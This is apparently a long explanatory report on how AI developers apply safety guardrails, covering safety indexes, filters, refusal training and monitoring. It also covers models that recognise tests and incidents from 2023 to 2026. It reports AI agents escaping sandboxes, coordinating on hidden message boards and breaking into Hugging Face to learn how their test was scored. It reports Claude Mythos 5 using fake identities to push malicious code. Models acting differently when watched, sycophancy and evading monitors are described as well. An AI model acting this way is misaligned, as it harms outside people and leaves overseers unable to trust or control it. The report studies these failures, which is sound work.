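Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, gave Fortune (2024) a more political explanation. He said people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized", and that his concerns began before the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Three board members who cared about such safety lost their seats afterwards. Kokotajlo said he could not see what was happening behind the scenes, but it looked to him as though Altman and OpenAI's president had been consolidating power. Such a power struggle could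 weaken safety teams even at a company without close rivals. Former staff also have grievances that may colour their accounts, and current staff have reasons to keep quiet.

In a similar dispute in 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. A company can spread safety specialists across its product teams to bring their work closer to the product or to reduce their independence, and an organisation chart won't show which it intended.

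### Independent grades and signs of improvement

The Future of Life Institute's index is the latest independent assessment of developers. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
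| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Four of the eight companies that the institute had graded before did worse, and only Meta improved. (The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for that grade.) The reviewers relied mainly on companies' disclosures, which they couldn't independently verify, so a secretive company and a careless one can get the same grade. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and this edition of the index added two indicators, so a small change in a grade could reflect the method as much as the company's behavior.

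Another index measures only openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first place in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that large developers want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Competition probably plays a part, because a company that reveals how it built a model also informs its rivals, but secrecy can also protect a company from lawsuits and criticism.

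Some safety practices, however, have become more thorough. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini was about 31 printed pages long, with roughly half of them on the most serious risks, and its GPT-6.2 card has a chapter on internal deployment. American and British government institutes tested GPT-5.5 before release, as did specialist firms in biology, cybersecurity and deception. OpenAI let some evaluators use a version without trained refusals and read the model's reasoning. Google and Meta also hired several outside firms, but Z.ai commissioned no outside tests.

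Some of these outside testers receive payment or free model access from the company they assess, and OpenAI and Google each have the final say over what their own cards include. The reviewers for the index found almost no truly independent audits. They also found no company that had run trials with people to measure how much its flagship model helps them do something dangerous.

Governments prompted several of the improvements. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess it. Laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and OpenAI has issued a separate governance framework explaining how it complies. The Future of Life Institute also links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines. However, these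 laws leave much of the content to the developer, and the frameworks still rarely include numerical thresholds that outsiders could use to tell when a company has broken its own rules.

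## How guardrails are added to a trained model

When a developer's tests reveal a dangerous capability, its safety framework usually calls for guardrails before release. A company that hosts its own model can train it to refuse harmful requests, which changes the model itself. It can also add four guardrails that leave the model unchanged: limits on who gets access, a filter on requests, a filter on replies, and monitoring of how people use the service.

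### Account limits and input filters

The company first looks at the account, and may check who the user is, where they work, how they pay and what they have asked for before. It uses this to decide which model the user gets, how many requests they can send and which filters apply. Most users barely notice, but people who need wider access have to go through vetting, which takes time and favours those with a well-known employer. Attackers can get around this layer by lying about who they are, taking over a trusted account or spreading their work over many accounts so that none looks unusual.

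Vetting users also doesn't stop the model itself from misbehaving. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a highly trustworthy customer, tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

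The next guardrail is the input filter, a classifier that reads the request and often the earlier conversation, and is usually much smaller than the model it protects. It scores the request for each kind of harm, and the company decides what score is high enough to block the request or, as with Fable, send it to a weaker model. The delay is usually short because the filter only reads text, but the main model must wait for it unless the two run side by side.

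Wrongly blocked requests are a bigger problem, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are for help with a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others will block 950 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests are harmless. If the company relaxes the filter until it flags only 0.1% of harmless requests, it might catch 80% of the dangerous ones. It would then block about 40,000 fewer harmless requests a day but let through 200 dangerous ones instead of 50.

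An input filter checks the question but not the answer. A user can hide the purpose of a request, or break a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless.

### How a model learns to refuse

A request that passes the filter reaches the model, which may still refuse it. The refusal adds no separate delay because it is the model's reply. Developers teach refusals in two stages, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning.

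The American company Reflection used both stages for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that it released in November. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company trained two "teachers" from the same pretrained model. The capability teacher learned programming, research and other work through reinforcement learning, with more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks. The safety teacher learned which requests to refuse and which to answer.

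To make examples for the safety teacher, Reflection gave a model a request along with Reflection's written safety policy, and had it produce several answers with the reasoning behind them. A second model removed any answer that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection left the policy out when it trained the teacher on these examples, so the teacher had to learn to apply the principles without seeing them. After each round, staff searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers or needless refusals and added them to the next round. In the final version, safety examples made up 1.6% of the teacher's training examples.

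In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge model approved the teacher's answer if it refused or redirected a harmful request, or if it answered a harmless one. The judge had information that the teacher lacked, such as the attacker's real goal when a request was disguised. The tasks included five harmful requests for every harmless one, and Reflection dropped tasks that the teacher already handled reliably.

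This stage made the teacher more cautious in general. Its refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% from the previous stage, but its answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Reflection then merged the two teachers by distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns to match what its teachers would have written. Merging undid much of the change, as refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%. After both steps, refusals of harmful requests were about 4% higher than before reinforcement learning, and answers to harmless requests were 1% or 2% lower.

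In Reflection's conversation tests, the released model refused 88.9% of harmful requests and 18.5% of harmless ones. The test sorts its requests by category of harm, so the model should refuse everyday questions far less often. When Reflection increased the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters in an early version, needless refusals fell by almost half, but performance on harmful requests got about 3% worse.

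Beam only partly fits the charge that developers build capability first and add safety later. The two teachers started from the same pretrained model, so Reflection could train safety alongside the newest capabilities instead of waiting until those were finished. But both teachers inherited everything the model had learned in pretraining.

### Why trained refusals can be shallow

Refusal training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge, and the knowledge stays in the weights. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the best result among 13 open-weight models. A score of 31% would beat the median expert. The result shows how much dangerous knowledge Beam's refusals must keep from users, but not whether Beam would help an attacker, because the test doesn't measure willingness.

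Beam may also stop refusing when the task changes. In another test, it worked as an agent and had to redesign DNA sequences to pass the safety screening used by companies that make DNA. It never refused. It wasn't especially good at the task, averaging 27.9% and placing eleventh out of 13, but the protection that comes from lack of skill will probably disappear as models improve.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that software could search for wording that turned a model's refusals into compliance. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few words of a reply. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If a reply starts with an apology, even a model without safety training is likely to continue with a refusal. Training can therefore produce good refusals by changing little more than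 how replies begin. If an attacker gets past that point, the model continues much as it would have before safety training.

Qi and colleagues also showed that further training can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless. For example, a customer who trains a model to summarise contracts gives it thousands of examples of following instructions and none of refusing. If the refusals depend on a small change to the first words of the model's reply, it doesn't take much training to reverse it.

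More recent experiments show the same pattern. Li and colleagues found that small models with standard safety training refused almost every openly harmful request but remained vulnerable to manipulated inputs and further training. They also trained tiny models on facts about invented drugs. One of these refused direct questions about how to hurt someone, but answered 43% of them after more training on harmless data. Its training data had never included such answers, and it had inferred them from ordinary medical facts. Anthropic's researchers easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, which suggests that current full-sized models can be fragile too.

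Developers can train a model to refuse even after a conversation has turned harmful. Reflection did this by including conversations with harmful material in the earlier turns and training the model to stop and refuse from there. This training targets the weakness that Qi and colleagues described. It can't prevent someone who has the weights of an open model like Beam from removing the refusals with further training.

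### Output filters and monitoring

An output filter checks the model's reply. It can catch requests that were too well disguised for the input filter, because a dangerous answer is often easier to recognise than a dangerous question. The company has to pay for a check on every reply. It can hold text back until the filter has checked it, which makes the service feel slower, or show the text immediately and cut it off if the filter flags it, by which time the user has read part of it. Wrong refusals are especially annoying with an output filter, since the user watches a useful answer disappear. The filter can fail when the text is in a form it doesn't recognise, when replies are harmless alone but harmful in combination, or when the model is an agent and the harm comes from its actions.

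Several imperfect layers can protect well if they fail independently. If the input filter, the trained refusals and the output filter each miss 10% of dangerous requests, only 0.1% get past all three. But attackers look for requests that get past every layer at once. If a disguise raises each layer's miss rate to 60%, about 22% of the disguised requests get through. Adding layers also blocks more harmless requests. If each layer wrongly stops 1% of them, the three together stop nearly 3%.

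The combined defences have improved. In December 2025, the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time the institute's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The experts could still bypass every system they tested, so the safeguards will deter a casual user but not a well-funded group that can put in several hours of expert work.

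The last layer is monitoring, which looks for patterns that a filter on a single message would miss. It covers account histories, groups of conversations and, for agents, the model's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor can trigger automatic safeguards or call in a human reviewer. Reviewing afterwards doesn't slow the user down, but it can't undo the harm. To stop an agent in time, the monitor has to check actions before they take effect. These checks take time and computing power, and every false alarm uses up a reviewer's attention or interrupts legitimate work.

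Developers commonly use one frontier model to watch another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This works best when the watched model has to write its plans down, and newer models need to do so less. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best model solved only problems that would take six minutes.

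AISI also asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The version of Claude Mythos 5.2 it tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of that model's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, which suggests that stronger sandboxes and monitors work well together. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

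### What developers gain by adding guardrails late

Guardrails added after training have advantages even for a company with no rivals. For example, staff can change a filter's threshold in hours and reverse a mistake just as quickly.

Staff can also aim a guardrail added after release at misuse they have observed, whereas before release they have to guess which misuses will matter. Suppose staff discover that a criminal group is using the model to write a particular kind of fraudulent invoice, and that only 1% of requests involve invoices. A filter applied only to those requests, with the same 0.5% error rate as before, would wrongly stop about 500 harmless requests a day instead of 50,000.

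Guardrails can also differ between users. A hospital pharmacist needs to know which doses are lethal, but the same answer could endanger an anonymous user in distress. If the developer removes the knowledge from the weights, the pharmacist loses it too. With outer guardrails, the developer can serve both from one model, as Anthropic does when it gives vetted partners Mythos and everyone else Fable.

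A company can loosen a filter as easily as tighten it, and outsiders may never notice. This makes it easy for a company to act on a clause that ties its safeguards to what rivals do, such as the one in OpenAI's framework.

### Why tests of finished models are becoming less informative

Developers rely heavily on tests of the finished model to decide which guardrails it needs. These tests are useful only if the model behaves in them as it would with real users, and models increasingly recognise tests. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. 凤凰网 also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

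The problem extends beyond the leading companies. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are in a safety test. During a biology test, Beam searched its environment for files that might contain grading rules or expected answers, but found nothing useful.

Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to try to measure how often models act on a suspicion that they are being tested, rather than just having one. It found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

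*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2 in a programming environment where it could cheat. The model took shortcuts in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, models will look safer than they are in tests they recognise.

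*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and a wrong purpose shifted its results in opposite directions. A model may therefore fail a safety test because it has misunderstood what the testers want, and look more dangerous than it is.

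Recognising that it is being tested can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. Because this error varies between models, developers can't correct for it as they could for a constant one, and behaviour test scores are less reliable than they used to be. Capability tests are less affected, at least when the model succeeds, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do so, whether or not it suspected a test.

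Developers are responding by looking beyond fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also covers monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of real deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release can no longer be the main means of control. It favours releasing models in stages, monitoring them in live use and requiring repeated authorisation. This would move more safety work to after release and make developers depend more on monitoring, which is getting harder.

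## Releases that were followed by new guardrails

Developers who rely on monitoring a model in live use will find some problems only after people have started using it. This has happened several times since 2023, and in 2026 serious failures also occurred in tests that outsiders were not supposed to notice. Each interval in the table runs from the release, or from the first unauthorised act in a test, to the main response.

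| Case | Start | Main response | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | 7 February 2023 | Limit on length of conversations, 17 February 2023 | 10 days |
| Update to OpenAI's GPT-4o | 25 April 2025 | Withdrawal, from 28 April 2025 | 3 days |
| Teenagers using ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Parental controls, 29 September 2025 | 504 days |
| Teenagers using Character.AI | September 2022 | End of open-ended chat for minors, 25 November 2025 | About 38 months |
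| Grok's image editing on X | Late December 2025 | Block on undressing real people, 14 January 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity test | 8 July 2026 | End of the test, 20 July 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | 25 July 2026 | End of the test, 28 July 2026 | 3 days |

### Chatbots that went wrong in public

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, to a limited group of users in February 2023. The company had tested it with staff and small groups of users, mostly as a search tool. Within days, people who talked with it for hours found that the chatbot could turn hostile or declare its love for them. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published one such conversation on 16 February.

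Microsoft said it hadn't fully foreseen people chatting for entertainment, and that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. It then limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, and began to relax the limits four days later. This was a typical late guardrail, since it left the model unchanged and prevented long conversations for everyone, including people who had been using them sensibly. Competition probably affected the timing of the launch. Google had announced its own chatbot the day before, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke openly about wanting to make Google respond.

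OpenAI's training for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o gave new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It had no specific test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. After the release, the model praised bad ideas and encouraged people in delusions and risky decisions.

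OpenAI changed the system prompt after two days and began restoring the old version of the model after three. It later said it would test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates before release, and treat such behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. Real use revealed the problem quickly but had also helped cause it, because users' ratings favoured answers they liked at the time. The trial users' approval was misleading for the same reason.

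### Harm to teenagers and to people in photographs

Harms that developed more slowly took much longer to lead to new guardrails. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. OpenAI denies causing his death, but acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a problem that a test made up of short exchanges would miss.

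OpenAI introduced parental controls 504 days after releasing GPT-4o and 34 days after the Raine family sued. Some of the work may have started before the lawsuit, but the short gap suggests that the delay came from OpenAI being slow to recognise the problem or prioritise it, rather than from the time needed to build the controls.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, had filters and a minimum age, but relied largely on users to state their age honestly. A 14-year-old user in Florida died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother sued the company that October. Over the next five months, Character.AI added warnings, a separate model for minors and reports for parents. It ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. This was the strongest protection and the most costly to the company, because conversation was its product.

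Grok's image editing harmed people who weren't using it. In late December 2025, xAI made it easy for users of the social network X to have Grok alter photographs other people had posted. xAI had published no safety tests of the feature. Users soon asked for sexualised versions of pictures of women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

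xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for the abuse instead of stopping it. On 14 January it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, so xAI didn't need to release the feature to learn how people would misuse it.

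### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests to see the models' full ability (OpenAI, 2026). It had also tested the sandbox the agents worked in. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server that was connected to the internet.

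The agents were supposed to work separately. Some used a server to leave messages for each other, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of this was done by a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and had never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, already on sale in a version with safeguards, played a smaller part.

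The 12 days in the table leave out several earlier warnings. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a run of the same cyber test, but they advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the server. Staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the server. They rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the crash didn't know about the message board, and agents had created a new one by 8 July.

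Hugging Face detected the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the following day as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were connected to the attack, about eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents going out of bounds.

OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. At its height, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board took part.

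OpenAI first reported that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored. Many could already produce the required answer by cheating, but expected an automated scorer to check how they had found it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

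Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents recognised that attacking another company was wrong, and a few refused to join in. OpenAI's own review found that similar cheating had earned rewards in training and had become more common as training went on. This makes OpenAI's explanation that the incident resulted from a rare combination of events seem less convincing.

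The outside investigators took no payment, but they spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They reported no important removals beyond those they marked. They didn't examine the earlier incidents in training, the company's response or its planned fixes, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. That account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company.

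OpenAI's products already had many of the guardrails that were missing from the test. When the company later reran the test with the instructions and software it gives customers, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

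OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also training models to report a broken task or stop, instead of looking for increasingly risky ways to finish it.

The response also slowed development. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the pause ended. Experts estimated that the computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, and the approaching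 release of Astra gave it another reason to add them.

### A government test and the models that followed

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Four days later, agents in a test at the UK AI Security Institute began taking unauthorised actions. The institute was running seven models on simulated computer networks, with the developers' cyber filters off. It had isolated the agents from its other systems but deliberately given them internet access, as was then common in such tests.

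AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut down the test within about an hour.

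Some of the tasks contained errors. In 7 of 10 runs with faulty instructions, Mythos 5 tried a route that the instructions had ruled out, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But these errors can't explain all the unauthorised actions, because agents also took them in runs where the intended solution was available.

AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. It had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI doesn't sell a product or have rivals, so competition can't have directly caused its delay. A race among developers may still make such delays more likely, since it gives testers less time to adapt to each new model.

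It is only partly clear why Mythos 5 behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

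OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator had left the connection open by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

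By the end of August, Anthropic had listed its changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A new classifier blocks attempts to break out of a test before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Some outside testers use Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic asked them to seal their sandboxes, check that every task is solvable and state plainly what is off limits.

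Later models used files or credentials from outside the sandbox much less often. In Anthropic's tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, which Help Net Security reported in November, Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 104 days after AISI shut down its test.

XenoSpectrum reports that when Anthropic and AISI re-examined the July incident in October, both found that newer models misbehaved far less. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training had contributed. AISI couldn't rule out that the models were being careful because they recognised a test, and Mythos 5.2 often suspects one. Both explanations may be partly right. The measured behaviour did improve, but it's uncertain how much of the improvement would carry over to a setting that the model takes to be real.

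### Releases where safeguards came first

Developers sometimes add guardrails before a failure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it switched on stricter protections the same day, including filters aimed at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic did this because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections under its safety framework, although it hadn't established that it was.

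The drawbacks of such filters seem tolerable. In a trial that Anthropic published in January 2025, an earlier version raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24% more computation. Nobody can say how many attacks the protections have prevented, because there is no record of weapons that were never built.

Developers can also fix problems in training before a model is finished. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to satisfy its graders instead of doing its tasks well. It threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. By spring, the company was producing new reinforcement learning tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes to them for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty and returned them to training only after fixing them.

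Anthropic tested the value of this work by training a model on 80 faulty tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that faulty tasks can cause such behaviour, though Anthropic doubts they are the only cause. Its checks also missed some faulty tasks, and reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings.

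The most cautious option is to keep a model from the public. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over almost nine months because it feared misuse. At the end, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics thought the company had exaggerated the danger. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But restricted access didn't prevent the summer's incidents, which happened during testing.

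### Why known failures give no failure rate

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often releases go wrong. Developers have released dozens of models since 2023, most without a public scandal, so a list of well-known cases makes failures look more common than they are.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search of about 141,000 test transcripts missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. The company found it in August while collecting files for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, but found no other case as serious.

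Four break-ins in 481 million transcripts isn't a useful rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to break into anything. Mythos 5's record at AISI, where it went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs (21%), isn't a useful rate either, because those runs combined open internet access, missing filters and some impossible tasks, which customers would rarely encounter together. To produce a meaningful rate, every developer would have to search its records in the same way and publish the number of comparable runs along with the number of failures.

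### Learning from real use

OpenAI and other developers defend gradual release by arguing that real use reveals harms that no laboratory test will find. They are right that testing can easily miss rare harms. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, a developer that tests it in 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases in that time.

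Some harms also depend on conditions testers can't easily reproduce, such as a lonely teenager returning to the same chatbot for months. Advocates add that gradual release gives schools, companies and governments time to adapt to each improvement, which would be harder if a developer worked in secret for years and then released something much more powerful.

The objection is that users are harmed while the developer learns. In the same example, a developer that reacts within three days, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, exposes about 300 people to the dangerous advice, while one that takes 504 days, as with parental controls, exposes about 50,000. The people in Grok's altered photographs and the staff of Hugging Face never agreed to take part. A later safeguard also can't bring back a child who has died or retrieve an image that strangers have copied.

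The economist Kenneth Rogoff makes a similar point about regulation in Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (2026). He argues that governments can correct rules that prove too strict, but society may be unable to correct the results of a rushed technology. His example is the Hugging Face attack. Most of the agents involved had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so Rogoff is mistaken in thinking that the models could probably have solved their task inside the sandbox. This error doesn't undermine his general argument, but rules that are too strict can also do lasting harm, for instance by delaying medical treatment for someone who is dying.

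Both sides have a point because the harms differ. Gradual release makes most sense when a harm is hard to foresee, quick to notice and easy to reverse. The Bing chatbot roughly met these conditions. Grok's image editing did not, because the abuse was foreseeable and victims couldn't undo it. The harm to teenagers was slow to appear and, in the worst cases, permanent.

Much also depends on what a developer means by "gradual". Microsoft began with a waiting list, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. Releasing an update to every user at once is much harder to defend as a way of learning, because releasing it to a smaller group would often have revealed the same problem while exposing fewer people to it. Even a small trial works only if the developer measures the right thing, and OpenAI's trial of its GPT-4o update measured users' approval instead.

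Developers can also learn a lot from a model without selling it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to reveal how a capable agent might fail. He now considers current models a rich source of such lessons, and the Hugging Face attack helped persuade him that developers should slow down to study them. OpenAI learned about impossible tasks and rewarded cheating from a prototype that no customer had used, but only after the prototype had attacked another company. Keeping a model inside the laboratory is therefore a safer way to learn only if the laboratory can contain it.

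## Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Pretraining data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, rather than restricting access to that knowledge after training. An attacker who gets past the finished model's filters or steals its weights should then find little to use. This matters most for open-weight models, which have no external safeguards.

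### How a filter works

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how they tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data at Anthropic. They started from written rules on what counts as harmful and built six kinds of classifier to detect it. They had no labelled documents for comparing the classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It answered ordinary science questions to produce harmless documents, and a version without refusal training answered weapons-related questions to produce harmful ones.

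Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate classifier, but running it over the whole corpus would have cost too much. A far smaller model, trained on labelled examples, was nearly as accurate. The team used the smaller model to score every document and removed those above a threshold. They then pretrained one model on the remaining text and another on the same amount of unfiltered text.

Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code found no significant loss. But even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing on the weapons-related questions, so this is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a frontier model.

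Surprisingly, the filtered model's dangerous knowledge went up slightly when Chen and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented documents on which Sonnet had scored best.

### Filtering against an attacker who has the weights

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering still works when an attacker can retrain the model. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They tried to filter out research that is related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself, as a stand-in for bioweapons knowledge.

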